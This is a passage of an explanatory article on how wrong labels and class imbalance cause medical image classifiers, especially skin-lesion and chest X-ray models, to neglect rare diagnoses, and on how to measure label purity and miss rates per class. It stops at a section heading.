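# Label noise and neglected minority classes in medical image classifiers: how it happens and how to measure it

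## Wrong labels, rare diagnoses and what it means to neglect a class

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a close-up of a mole, and returns a diagnosis. Developers build one by training a neural network on thousands of images, each labelled with the diagnosis on file. In most such collections, some labels are wrong, which is known as label noise, and a few common conditions supply most of the images while rare ones supply a handful. In *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks*, Khanal, Dai and colleagues (2024) deliberately mislabelled half of the training images in a skin-lesion dataset, then trained with Co-teaching, a standard method for coping with wrong labels. None of the images that the method kept as trustworthy was a correctly labelled dermatofibroma, a benign and fairly rare skin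 growth.

### How a classifier learns from labels

Every training image carries a recorded label, the diagnosis that the dataset gives for it. The true label is the condition that the image really shows, and often nobody knows it for certain. For each image the network computes one score per diagnosis, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σ exp(s(j)), with the sum over all diagnoses j

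Here s(c) is the score for diagnosis c. If a network with three possible diagnoses scores an image 2.0 for naevus (an ordinary mole), 0.75 for melanoma and 0.05 for dermatofibroma, the probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

Training needs a measure of how badly these probabilities fit the recorded label. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded label, averaged over the N training images:

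L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(recorded label of image i)

If the recorded label of the example image is naevus, its loss is −ln 0.70, or 0.36. If the recorded label is dermatofibroma, the loss is −ln 0.10, or 2.30, more than six times as much for the same image and probabilities. The calculation does not use the true label, so the loss alone cannot show whether a value of 2.30 comes from a clerical error or from a correctly labelled dermatofibroma that the network cannot yet recognise.

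The training program works through the images in small batches, adjusting the network's internal weights a little at a time to reduce the loss. One full pass over the training images is an epoch. Hernández-Pérez, Combalia and colleagues (2024), who presented *BCN20000*, a collection of 18,946 skin images from a Barcelona hospital, trained their networks for up to 130 epochs, so a single wrong label could push the weights in the wrong direction up to 130 times. Developers keep some images, called the test set, out of training and use them to judge the finished classifier.

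### Where recorded labels come from

Many labels record one person's reading, and that person may not be a specialist. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses DRTiD, a set of 3,100 retinal photographs from community screening. Community health workers first graded the photographs for the severity of diabetic eye disease. Experts later agreed on a second set of grades, which researchers can use to check the first.

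Software can also introduce wrong labels. For CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, a program extracted the labels from the radiologists' written reports. The program makes mistakes, and the rules that developers apply to its output can add more. For example, Ma, Hou and colleagues follow the standard practice of counting a finding that the program marks "uncertain" as absent, so a patient who did have the condition is labeled as not having it.

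Asking several readers helps, but it does not guarantee a correct label. *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems* (Wei, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 60 papers and found that estimates of the variability between readers, or between two readings by the same person, range from 5% to 40%, depending on the speciality and the dataset. When two readers give different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong, but these figures are not error rates because two readers who agree can both be wrong.

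A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines the tissue itself, is the strongest of the common sources of labels, but someone still has to turn the report into a label. In *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) describe assembling 10,015 images of pigmented skin lesions. They found typing errors, clashing terminologies and several diagnoses for one lesion in the pathology records, and they excluded the ambiguous cases. Pathology confirmed 53.3% of the dataset. The remaining labels rest on confocal microscopy (a way of viewing living skin at near-cellular resolution), follow-up that showed a naevus to be stable, or the same benign diagnosis made independently by two of the authors.

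The strength of the confirmation therefore depends on the diagnosis. Hernández-Pérez and colleagues had a pathologist's confirmation for every melanoma, but could include a benign lesion on the clinical opinion of two experienced dermatologists. In HAM10000, follow-up supports only the naevus labels, because dermatologists do not usually monitor dermatofibromas. A single error rate for a whole dataset can hide large differences of this kind.

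### Three patterns of error

A table of flip probabilities is a convenient way to describe label noise. Each row is a true label, each column is a recorded label, and each cell gives the chance that an image of the row's condition is given the column's label. The table below shows two patterns of label noise, using invented numbers.

| True label | Uniform: recorded as naevus | Uniform: as melanoma | Uniform: as dermatofibroma | Rare-to-common: as naevus | Rare-to-common: as melanoma | Rare-to-common: as dermatofibroma |
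|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naevus | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Melanoma | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Dermatofibroma | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Under uniform noise, every label has the same probability of being wrong, here 20%, and all the wrong diagnoses are equally likely. Khanal and colleagues used this pattern. The definition may differ between papers. Ma, Hou and colleagues describe drawing the replacement label from all classes, including the true one. If so, a nominal rate of 50% with eight classes would leave only about 44% of the labels wrong.

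Rare-to-common noise consists mostly of errors that label a rare condition as a common one. In the table, 38% of dermatofibromas are labelled as naevi, while hardly any naevi are labelled as dermatofibromas.

Image-dependent noise does not fit into one table, because each image needs its own row: the chance and direction of an error depend on what the image looks like. To simulate it, Ma, Hou and colleagues train a network on a clean reference set and use it to compute the probability of each diagnosis for every training image. They remove the true diagnosis and rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1. Then they draw an error rate for the image from a bell curve centred on the noise level they want. With a probability equal to that error rate, they replace the true label with one drawn from the rescaled probabilities. Suppose the network gives an image of a dermatofibroma probabilities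 of 0.50 for dermatofibroma, 0.45 for naevus and 0.05 for melanoma, and the image's error rate is 20%. Its label stays correct with probability 0.80, becomes naevus with probability 0.18 and becomes melanoma with probability 0.02.

This is surely closer to how people err than uniform noise is, since a dermatofibroma is unlikely to be mistaken for each of the other diagnoses equally often. Wei and colleagues consider image-dependent noise the most convincing simulation, but they found that researchers rarely use it. Results from uniform noise are therefore good evidence about how a training method behaves, but weaker evidence about what will happen in a hospital.

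### Common and rare classes

A class is one of the diagnoses that the classifier can return. Class imbalance means that the classes differ greatly in their number of images. A class with many images is a majority class, and one with few is a minority class. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. In *Strategies for Class-Imbalanced Learning in Multi-Sensor Medical Imaging*, Zhou, Gao and Huang (2026) call a dataset imbalanced when this ratio exceeds 3 and severely imbalanced when it is between 10 and 100.

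The skin-lesion datasets HAM10000 and ISIC-2019 recur in research on noisy labels. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC, 2019) released ISIC-2019 for a public competition, with 25,331 training images in eight classes. The HAM10000 counts below come from Tschandl and colleagues, and the ISIC-2019 counts come from *A novel approach toward skin cancer classification through fused deep features*.

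| Diagnosis | HAM10000 | ISIC-2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Naevus | 6,705 | 12,875 |
| Melanoma | 1,113 | 4,522 |
| Benign keratosis | 1,099 | 2,624 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 514 | 3,323 |
| Actinic keratosis (in HAM10000 with Bowen's disease) | 327 | 867 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | no separate class | 628 |
| Vascular lesion | 142 | 253 |
| Dermatofibroma | 115 | 239 |
| Imbalance ratio | 58 | 54 |

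Both ratios are severe by Zhou and colleagues' standard, but they do not measure how common the conditions are in the population. More than half of the naevi in HAM10000 (3,720 of 6,705) come from a single Viennese series, drawn largely from a programme that photographs high-risk patients' moles at regular visits.

The rare classes also contain fewer distinct lesions than their image counts suggest, because HAM10000 and BCN20000 both include multiple images of the same lesion. BCN20000 averages more than three images per lesion. The two datasets in the table also overlap, since ISIC-2019 draws on both HAM10000 and BCN20000. The 115 dermatofibroma images in HAM10000 and the 124 in the training part of BCN20000 add up to exactly the 239 in ISIC-2019. An experiment on ISIC-2019 that replicates a finding from HAM10000 is therefore partly based on the same dermatofibromas.

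Class imbalance makes label noise easy to overlook. Applying the invented rare-to-common probabilities to the naevi, melanomas and dermatofibromas of HAM10000 gives an error rate of only about 4.5% across the three classes, but 40% of the dermatofibromas would be mislabelled. Dermatofibroma is benign, but the same problem could affect squamous cell carcinoma, a cancer with only 628 images in ISIC-2019.

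### Accuracy, recall and precision

The same blindness affects the most familiar score. Imagine a classifier tested on 1,000 images whose true labels are known, with these results:

| True label | Classified as naevus | As melanoma | As dermatofibroma | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naevus | 880 | 18 | 2 | 900 |
| Melanoma | 24 | 56 | 0 | 80 |
| Dermatofibroma | 15 | 3 | 2 | 20 |

Overall accuracy is the share of images the classifier gets right. The correct answers lie on the diagonal, so accuracy is (880 + 56 + 2) / 1,000, or 93.8%.

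Per-class recall is calculated along a row. It is the share of test images truly showing a condition that the classifier identifies: 880 of 900 naevi (98%), 56 of 80 melanomas (70%) and 2 of 20 dermatofibromas (10%). When there are only two classes, doctors call the recall of the diseased class sensitivity.

Precision is calculated down a column, as the share of images assigned to a condition that actually show it. The classifier assigned four images to dermatofibroma and was right about two, a precision of 50%. For melanoma, it was right about 56 of 77, or 73%.

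Now suppose that the classifier never predicts dermatofibroma and labels those four images as naevi instead. It now correctly classifies the two naevi it had mistaken for dermatofibromas, but misses the two dermatofibromas it had found. Recall for dermatofibroma falls to zero, and overall accuracy is still 93.8%. This happens because overall accuracy is an average of the class recalls weighted by the number of test images in each class, and dermatofibroma makes up 2% of the test images.

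### When low recall amounts to neglect

Low recall alone does not show that wrong labels did harm, since some conditions are hard to recognise however good the labels are. In *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, Ma, Han and Liu (2026) trained a network on ISIC-2019 with the labels as released and with measures to strengthen the rare classes. On held-out images, it reached a recall of 0.88 for dermatofibroma, the smallest class, but only 0.42 for actinic keratosis, which has more than three times as many images. The same design, trained and tested on BCN20000, reached a recall of only 0.39 for dermatofibroma. A recall below a fixed cut-off, such as 0.5, is therefore not reliable evidence of damage from label noise.

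A model neglects a minority class when its recall on that class is far below what the same network would reach with correct training labels and the same images, training procedure and test set. A drop in recall from 0.90 with correct labels to 0.10 with noisy ones is neglect. If recall only drops from 0.42 to 0.40, the class is difficult even with correct labels, and correcting them will improve recall very little.

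The definition is imprecise because no one has set a threshold for "far below", and with only 20 test images of the class, a single case moves recall by five percentage points. It is also easier to apply in an experiment, where researchers who corrupt labels on purpose can train on both the original and corrupted versions. A hospital with a noisy dataset has no correct version, so it must estimate the recall its model would have reached with correct labels.

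### Methods that try to withstand wrong labels

Most of the training methods designed for noisy labels belong to one of four families, and some combine two.

- Robust losses replace cross-entropy with a formula that limits how hard one badly fitting label can pull on the weights.
- Methods based on an estimated flip table work out how often each diagnosis turns into each of the others, and correct the loss to match.
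- Label correction replaces suspect labels, either with the network's own prediction or with a new reading by an expert.
- Clean-sample selection trains only on the images whose labels an algorithm judges to be correct, in most versions those with the smallest loss.

Co-teaching is a clean-sample selection method. Wei and colleagues prefer to correct suspect images or give them less weight rather than discard them, because an algorithm that discards images with badly fitting labels can also discard difficult images that are correctly labelled.

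## Finding out how often each diagnosis is mislabelled

A developer who suspects wrong labels needs to know which diagnoses they affect, because a dataset with few errors overall can still have a rare class whose labels are mostly wrong. Experts can check this directly by re-reading some images from every class. Statistical estimates can supplement the re-reading, but they are least reliable for the classes with the fewest images.

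### Two error rates for each class

Label purity is the share of images labelled with a diagnosis that truly show it. The miss rate is the share of images truly showing a diagnosis that have a different label. If purity is low for dermatofibroma, for example, the network learns that class largely from images of other things. A high miss rate means that real dermatofibromas are used as training examples of other classes, such as naevi.

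The table below applies the invented rare-to-common probabilities from the previous section to the naevi, melanomas and dermatofibromas of HAM10000.

| Recorded label | True naevi | True melanomas | True dermatofibromas | Total | Label purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naevus | 6,571 | 167 | 44 | 6,782 | 97% |
| Melanoma | 67 | 935 | 2 | 1,004 | 93% |
| Dermatofibroma | 67 | 11 | 69 | 147 | 47% |
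| Total | 6,705 | 1,113 | 115 | 7,933 | |
| Miss rate | 2% | 16% | 40% | | |

Only 1% of the 6,705 naevi are labelled dermatofibroma, but that is 67 images, almost as many as the 69 correctly labelled dermatofibromas. The purity of a rare class therefore depends heavily on small error rates in the common classes.

### Re-reading a sample of every class

A check of label purity has four steps.

1. Sort the images by recorded label and draw the same number at random from each class, with no more than one image per patient or lesion.
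2. Shuffle the images together and have two experts read each one independently, without seeing its recorded label. They choose from the full list of diagnoses or answer that they cannot tell.
3. Have a third, more senior expert settle the disagreements.
4. Count the settled diagnoses within each recorded class. To estimate totals for the whole dataset, multiply each count by the size of the recorded class and divide by the number of images drawn from it.

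Sampling by class matters because 300 images taken at random from the 7,933 above would include only five or six recorded dermatofibromas. Taking only one image per patient keeps a few people from dominating the sample. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, found that 43% of the patients in ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, supply 84% of its images. Many of these patients are probably in intensive care, with daily X-rays that hardly change. *Multi-task Learning for Chest X-ray Abnormality Classification on Noisy Labels* (2019) used a sampling design similar to the one above. The sample had 50 X-rays per abnormality and 50 with none, avoiding repeat patients, and two radiologists judged every abnormality on every image.

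Experts who can see the recorded label may look for signs that support it, which will make the measured purity too high. One expert is not enough, because experts can disagree. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two consultant radiologists read the same 650 chest X-rays. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.67 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) but only 0.15 for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung).

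A senior radiologist settled these disagreements, usually in favour of the reader who had reported a finding. For atelectasis, counting the finding as present when either reader reported it matched the settled labels with a kappa of about 0.90, compared with 0.21 when both readers had to report it. A team that cannot afford a third expert would therefore miss many real cases if it required both readers to report a finding.

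The readers also need a written rule for what counts as wrong, because purity figures are comparable only if the readers followed similar rules. Oakden-Rayner judged the same images by two rules. The permissive rule accepted a label if the image could plausibly show the finding, and 76% of the oedema labels were correct by that standard. Under the other rule, which was closer to clinical practice, 40% were correct. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark of skin images, uses an even more cautious standard and counts a label as an error only if medical crowd workers judged it "clearly wrong".

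A skin lesion's original label may be more reliable than a new diagnosis made from the photograph to check it. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) examines skin images that neural networks consistently misclassified. Of the 254 from HAM10000, 245 had a diagnosis confirmed under the microscope, so wrong labels are an unlikely explanation for most of them. Dermatologists also struggled with the difficult images, on which their sensitivity for melanoma was only 0.53. Where a biopsy exists, reviewers should check the label against the pathology report.

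### How many images to re-read

The table shows what can be learned about one class from a sample of a given size. The middle column gives a 95% confidence interval calculated with Wilson's formula, which suits small samples. The last column gives the error rate at which a sample of that size would still have a 5% chance of containing no errors.

| Images re-read | Plausible error rate if 20% of them are mislabelled | Highest plausible error rate if none is mislabelled |
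|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8–42% | 14% |
| 50 | 11–33% | 6% |
| 100 | 13–29% | 3% |
| 200 | 15–26% | 1.5% |
| 400 | 16–24% | 0.7% |

Checking fifty images per class is enough to distinguish a class with 10% wrong labels from one with 50%, but not from one with 20%. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), radiologists rated only 15 marked image regions per finding, and the results for individual findings have Wilson intervals. Experts can re-read every image in a class of 115, which removes the sampling uncertainty and leaves only their own mistakes.

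### Searching the large classes for missed cases

Re-reading the images recorded as dermatofibroma will not find the dermatofibromas recorded as something else. In the HAM10000 example, 44 of the 46 missed cases are among the 6,782 recorded naevi. A random sample of 100 recorded naevi has about a 52% chance of containing none of them, which would give an estimated miss rate of zero when the true rate is 40%. If the sample contains one, the estimate rises to about 50%, because each sampled image represents about 68 in the full class. Even a sample of 500 would contain only about three on average.

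To find missed cases more efficiently, a developer can rank the recorded naevi by the probability a network gives to dermatofibroma, or search the written reports for that word, and have experts re-read the top few hundred. The experts should also re-read a random sample of the rest, because a network trained on wrong labels may rank some missed cases low.

Suppose the 300 highest-ranked naevi include 30 dermatofibromas, and 300 drawn at random from the other 6,482 include none. Finding none in 300 rules out only rates above about 1%, so those 6,482 could plausibly hold up to about 64. With 69 correctly labelled dermatofibromas, the miss rate is at least 30% and could be as high as 58%. The range is wide, but even the low end shows that the class has a labelling problem.

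The organisers of a 2026 competition on rare chest findings carried out a search of this kind. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) reports that they picked 159 X-rays for the "potential presence" of at least one of six conditions, including goitre (an enlarged thyroid) and osteopenia (low bone density). Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, report that two radiologists both found a target condition in 30 images and disagreed on 53. A third radiologist confirmed a target condition in 49 of the 53, bringing the total to 79 images.

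Half of the candidates were therefore real cases, a much higher share than random sampling would give. But each of the 49 had been missed by one of the first two readers, so on average each reader missed about 31% of the confirmed cases. The third radiologist knew that the images had been chosen for rare findings and may have been inclined to confirm them. Even so, a single reader would probably miss many rare cases.

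Images labelled as normal are a natural place to look for unrecorded rare conditions, because they often form the largest class in a dataset and may show conditions that were missing from the list of labels. MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays, originally had 14 classes, and "No Finding" meant that none of the other 13 applied. *CXR-LT 2024* (2025) points out that after an expansion to 26 classes, an image labelled "No Finding" may show one of the 12 added abnormalities. In the training data for the 2026 competition, a condition likewise counted as absent unless a label taken from the report matched it.

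### What re-reading has found in chest X-rays

The labels of ChestX-ray14 come from software that searched radiologists' reports for keywords. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, reviewed 50 images from each recorded class. The table gives some of the results, with Wilson intervals added for the permissive rule.

| Recorded finding | Purity, permissive rule | 95% interval | Purity, clinical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
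| Hernia | 94% | 84–98% | 78% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 90% | 79–96% | 90% |
| No finding | 76% | 63–86% | 62% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 70% | 56–81% | 52% |
| Pneumonia | 60% | 46–72% | 50% |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | 46% | 33–60% | 26% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 7–26% | 10% |

Hernia is the rarest class, with less than 0.5% of the images, yet its labels were the most often correct. Oakden-Rayner also saw many hernias without the label while browsing the collection, but did not count them. The miss rate for hernia is therefore unknown, and the 94% would be a misleading measure of how well the dataset covers the condition.

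The emphysema labels were unreliable because the software did not distinguish the lung disease from subcutaneous emphysema, which is air under the skin. The patient had subcutaneous emphysema in 86% of the images. The pneumothorax labels looked accurate overall, but purity was only 60% among images without chest drains. In 80% of the positive cases, the patient had already been treated with a drain, often with no other sign of the condition, so a network could score well on this class by recognising drains.

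These figures come from one radiologist who knew each recorded label and checked only whether it applied, which would tend to make purity look higher than it is. Oakden-Rayner also did a blind re-read of 714 randomly sampled studies from MURA, a collection of arm, hand and shoulder X-rays that radiologists had marked as normal or abnormal. The sample was large enough to estimate miss rates because the two classes are of similar size. Only 8% of the studies with fractures were labelled "normal", compared with 40% of those with degenerative joint disease. One possible reason is that radiologists considered worn joints normal for the patient's age.

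In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) had two radiologists check 20 images from each of six recorded classes in each of two datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

| Recorded label | CheXpert: confirmed by expert 1 / expert 2 | MIMIC-CXR: confirmed by expert 1 / expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85% / 75% | 85% / 80% |
| Cardiomegaly | 50% / 65% | 80% / 95% |
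| Pleural effusion | 70% / 65% | 55% / 70% |
| Pneumonia | 35% / 15% | 45% / 40% |
| Pneumothorax | 20% / 40% | 30% / 40% |
| Lung cancer | 30% / 40% | 15% / 30% |

The labelling software clearly caused some of the errors. One MIMIC-CXR image is labelled pneumonia although its report concludes that there is "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia". Other errors may occur because the images are hard to read. The experts, who saw the recorded labels, gave opposite answers for 23 of the 120 CheXpert images. In 21 of those, one expert accepted the label while the other saw nothing abnormal or could not make out the condition. With 20 images per class, a measured purity of 20% is also compatible with a true purity of 8% to 42%. The experts rejected about half of the CheXpert labels they checked, but that is not the error rate of the whole dataset, because they read the same number of images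 from each class, regardless of its size.

Neither check measured miss rates, but Fytas and colleagues did. They had the same two radiologists label the 650 X-rays without seeing the reports, and the reports without seeing the X-rays. Across 12 conditions, 469 of the 794 findings present on the images (59%) were negative in the reports, and 245 of the 618 findings present in the reports (40%) were negative on the images. If the image labels are correct, the report labels have a miss rate of at least 59% and a purity of at most 60%.

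That assumption may be wrong, because the radiologists who wrote the reports knew the patients' histories and the image readers did not. A radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever may have good reason to call a faint shadow pneumonia. The labels might then be right about the patient but poor training data for a network that is given only the image.

None of this work establishes how often rare conditions are mislabelled. Fytas and colleagues limited their main analysis to the four conditions with at least 50 positive cases, leaving out the other eight. *CheXpert* (2019) chose its 14 labels partly by how often the findings appeared in reports, so many rarer conditions have no label to check.

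### Labels extracted by language models

Large language models can now do the work of the older keyword programs. *Med-AR* (2026) used one to extract a longer list of findings from the MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert reports. Different models agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.83, or 0.87 when related findings were grouped. Most of the remaining disagreements were about names, such as "effusion" versus "pleural effusion".

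Agreement between models is limited evidence that their labels are correct, because they can all make the same mistake. *Med-AR* had no expert labels for comparison, so it could not report a purity or a miss rate. Better extraction would probably prevent errors like the emphysema mix-up, but even perfect extraction cannot recover a rare finding that the radiologist never wrote down. In the study by Fytas and colleagues, two radiologists agreed almost perfectly on which reports described consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), with a kappa of 0.94, but the resulting labels matched the image labels with a kappa of only about 0.22.

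### Retinal photographs and skin lesions

Kaggle DR is a public collection of 88,702 retinal photographs, graded for the severity of diabetic eye disease. *Improving Medical Image Classification with Label Noise Using Dual-uncertainty Estimation* (2021) cites an estimate that 30–40% of the collection's labels are wrong. Ju, Wang and colleagues had more than ten ophthalmologists relabel it, and released the result as Kaggle DR+. The table shows the counts for the images they selected, each of which has a single disease label.

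| Grade | Original labels | After re-reading | Highest possible purity of the original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8,001 | 11,739 | no limit |
| Mild | 2,978 | 1,068 | 36% |
| Moderate | 6,866 | 3,359 | 49% |
| Severe | 1,142 | 429 | 38% |
| Proliferative (most advanced) | 888 | 190 | 21% |
| Another disease | not available | 3,036 | not applicable |

The last column is calculated from the counts. The ophthalmologists called only 190 photographs proliferative, so at most 190 of the 888 original proliferative labels, or 21%, could be correct. This assumes that both columns cover the same photographs, which is nearly true, since they total 19,875 and 19,821.

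The errors here inflated the rare grades, which is the opposite of what rare-to-common noise does. But part of the change comes from the new category for other diseases. In one of Ju and colleagues' examples, a photograph originally graded as proliferative went into that category even though one of the two doctors had still noted proliferative disease. The miss rates remain unknown because the totals do not show how each of the 190 photographs was originally graded.

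Each photograph in DRTiD has one grade from a health worker and one from an expert. Cross-tabulating these would be enough to calculate both rates for every grade, but Ma and colleagues don't report error rates by grade in their description of the dataset.

No published re-reading of the skin datasets appears to give an error rate for dermatofibroma. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) contains a figure that could be mistaken for one. The paper simulates several readers for ISIC-2019, and its table of label flips leaves 87% of dermatofibromas and 91% of vascular lesions in the right class. Those values were set to match how often readers agreed with one another in an earlier study, so they are assumptions about readers rather than measurements of errors in the dataset.

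### Purity when the noise is uniform

Under uniform noise, purity can be calculated exactly. Let a dataset have N images in K classes, n of which truly belong to class c, and let each label be wrong with probability p. On average, (1 − p) × n images of class c keep their correct label. Each of the N − n other images receives a wrong label with probability p, and that label is c in one case out of K − 1. The number of wrong arrivals in class c is therefore p × (N − n) / (K − 1), which gives:

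purity of c = (1 − p)n / [(1 − p)n + p(N − n)/(K − 1)]

If all classes are the same size, purity simplifies to 1 − p, the share of correct labels in the dataset. With unequal classes it can be far lower. For example, a training split with 70% of ISIC-2019 has 17,731 images in eight classes, including about 167 dermatofibromas and 9,013 naevi. At p = 0.5, the dermatofibroma class keeps 167 × 0.5, or about 84, correct labels and gains 0.5 × 17,564 / 7, or about 1,255, wrong ones. Its purity is therefore 84 / 1,339, or about 6%.

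| Share of wrong labels | Correct dermatofibroma labels | Wrong dermatofibroma labels | Dermatofibroma purity | Naevus purity | Imbalance ratio by recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 167 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 54 |
| 5% | 159 | 125 | 56% | 99% | 30 |
| 10% | 150 | 251 | 37% | 98% | 21 |
| 20% | 134 | 502 | 21% | 97% | 12 |
| 50% | 84 | 1,255 | 6% | 88% | 4 |

A dermatofibroma is no more likely to lose its label than a naevus, so the difference in purity comes entirely from how many images of other diagnoses could be mislabelled as each one. Most dermatofibroma labels are wrong when p exceeds about 6%.

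The recorded counts don't show this. At p = 0.5, the recorded dermatofibroma class is eight times its true size, and the imbalance ratio appears to fall from 54 to about 4. The dataset is severely imbalanced, but would look moderately imbalanced by the thresholds of Zhou and colleagues. A developer who saw 1,339 recorded dermatofibromas might think the class needed no special care, even though only 84 of them are usable.

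The same reasoning works for any flip table. The number of correct labels in class c is the number of images that truly belong to c multiplied by the probability that they keep their label. The number of wrong labels in c is the sum, over all the other classes, of each class's size multiplied by the probability that its images are labelled c. Real errors are rarely uniform. In a hospital, hardly any naevi may be mislabelled as dermatofibromas, so the dermatofibroma class can be nearly pure and still have lost many of its members. The uniform formula therefore cannot replace re-reading the images. Very low purity in a small class does also occur outside simulations, as in the original proliferative grades in Kaggle DR+.

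### Estimating the flip table from a trained network

Re-reading images is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to estimate the flip table from the noisy data alone. One of the best known is confident learning.

1. Divide the training images into, say, five parts. Train a network on four of them and use it to compute probabilities for the fifth, and repeat until every image has probabilities from a network that did not train on it.
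2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all images recorded as it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each image, list the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. Treat the most probable class on the list as the image's likely true label. If the list is empty, leave the image out.
4. Count the images for each combination of recorded and likely true label. Scale the counts so that each recorded class has its actual size, then divide by the total for each likely true class to get the flip probabilities.

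Suppose the thresholds are 0.80 for naevus, 0.45 for melanoma and 0.15 for dermatofibroma, and the network gives an image labelled as naevus probabilities of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20 for these classes. Only dermatofibroma reaches its threshold, so the method counts the image as a dermatofibroma mislabelled as a naevus. With a single threshold of 0.5 for all classes, it would have counted the image as a correctly labelled naevus. Separate thresholds help to compensate for a network that is usually less confident about rare classes.

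They do so only if the rare class's threshold is close to the value correct labels would give. In the ISIC-2019 example with 20% uniform noise, about 79% of the images recorded as dermatofibroma show something else. If the network gives dermatofibroma an average probability of 0.50 on the real ones and 0.05 on the rest, the threshold is 0.21 × 0.50 + 0.79 × 0.05, or about 0.14, instead of 0.50. At 0.14, an unusual naevus that narrowly misses the naevus threshold can easily count as a dermatofibroma.

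Mislabelling rates are also harder to estimate for rare classes because they have so few images. If 2% of the 167 dermatofibromas were mislabelled as vascular lesions, that cell of the table would depend on about three images. An error in a common class's row can do more harm. If the method wrongly classes 1% of the naevi as dermatofibromas, it adds about 90 images to a class with only 167 true members. A network that has barely learned to recognise the rare class also has little basis for finding cases of it that were mislabelled.

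Other estimators have similar problems. Many rely on anchor points, which are images that almost certainly belong to one class. The network may not be able to identify any in a small class with noisy labels. Ma and colleagues include two methods that don't need anchor points: T-Revision, which adjusts an initial flip table during training, and VolMinNet, which searches for the most compact table that fits the data. Both still produce a single table, which cannot represent noise that depends on the image.

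Some methods estimate only a single noise rate for the whole dataset. Li and Tarroni (2024), in *Sample selection with noise rate estimation in noise learning*, corrupted the labels of five medical datasets at known rates, trained a network on each, and recorded the distribution of losses. They then used linear regression to predict a new dataset's noise rate from its losses. This overall rate cannot show whether a rare class is mislabelled more often than the others.

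These estimates are still useful for deciding which images experts should read first. A developer can give the experts every recorded dermatofibroma, along with the recorded naevi that the method classifies as dermatofibromas, and then replace the estimated probabilities for the rare class with the experts' counts.

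## How ordinary training turns wrong labels into missed rare diagnoses

Two datasets can have the same share of wrong labels and produce very different classifiers. Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy on the recorded labels, with no step to identify the wrong ones. Some patterns of error would change the predictions of even a perfect learner with unlimited images. Others would not, but they leave the network too few correctly labelled examples of a rare diagnosis to learn to recognise it.

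### Uniform noise does not change the best answer

An ideal classifier computes the exact probability of every diagnosis for each image and picks the most probable one. A flexible network with unlimited training images would come close to this, but it would learn the probabilities of the recorded labels rather than the true diagnoses. It would therefore match the ideal classifier only on images where the most probable recorded label is also the most probable true diagnosis.

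With uniform noise, this holds up to a very high error rate. Let t(c) be the probability that an image truly shows diagnosis c, r(c) the probability that its recorded label is c, e the error rate and K the number of diagnoses. Then:

r(c) = (1 − e) × t(c) + [e / (K − 1)] × (1 − t(c))

The first term covers images of c that keep their label, and the second covers images of other diagnoses that receive the label c by mistake. Collecting the terms in t(c) gives:

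r(c) = e / (K − 1) + [1 − eK / (K − 1)] × t(c)

The two constants are the same for every diagnosis, so the diagnoses keep their order as long as the number multiplying t(c) is positive. It is positive when e is below (K − 1)/K, which is 87.5% for eight classes. Suppose half the labels are wrong and an image has a 60% chance of being a dermatofibroma and a 40% chance of being a naevus. Its recorded label then has a 33% chance of being dermatofibroma, a 24% chance of being naevus and a 7% chance of being each of the other six diagnoses, so dermatofibroma still comes first.

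Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that below this threshold, a network will reach the ideal decision as the data grow without limit, provided its estimates converge to the probabilities of the recorded labels. They also trained networks on ten-class sets of handwritten digits and everyday photographs, and accuracy fell very slowly until the label error rate neared 90%.

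The proof assumes unlimited data, which a rare class never has. In the example, noise shrinks dermatofibroma's lead from 0.20 to 0.09, and detecting the smaller lead equally reliably takes about three times as many similar images. If only three training images look like a certain kind of dermatofibroma and half the labels are wrong, the chance that at least two of the three are labeled correctly is only 50%. With 30 similar images, the correct label would almost certainly be the most common one. Uniform noise therefore harms rare classes mainly because they have so few images.

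The model must also be flexible. In *Classification with imperfect training labels*, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) simulated two overlapping classes, containing 90% and 10% of cases, and flipped 30% of the labels at random. As the data grew, a method that classifies each case by its most similar neighbours approached the lowest possible error rate, 7.0%. Linear discriminant analysis, which draws a straight boundary based on the averages and sizes of the recorded classes, did not. The noise had raised the smaller class's recorded share from 10% to 34%, and linear discriminant analysis uses that recorded share to place its boundary.

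### Rare-to-common noise moves the cut-off

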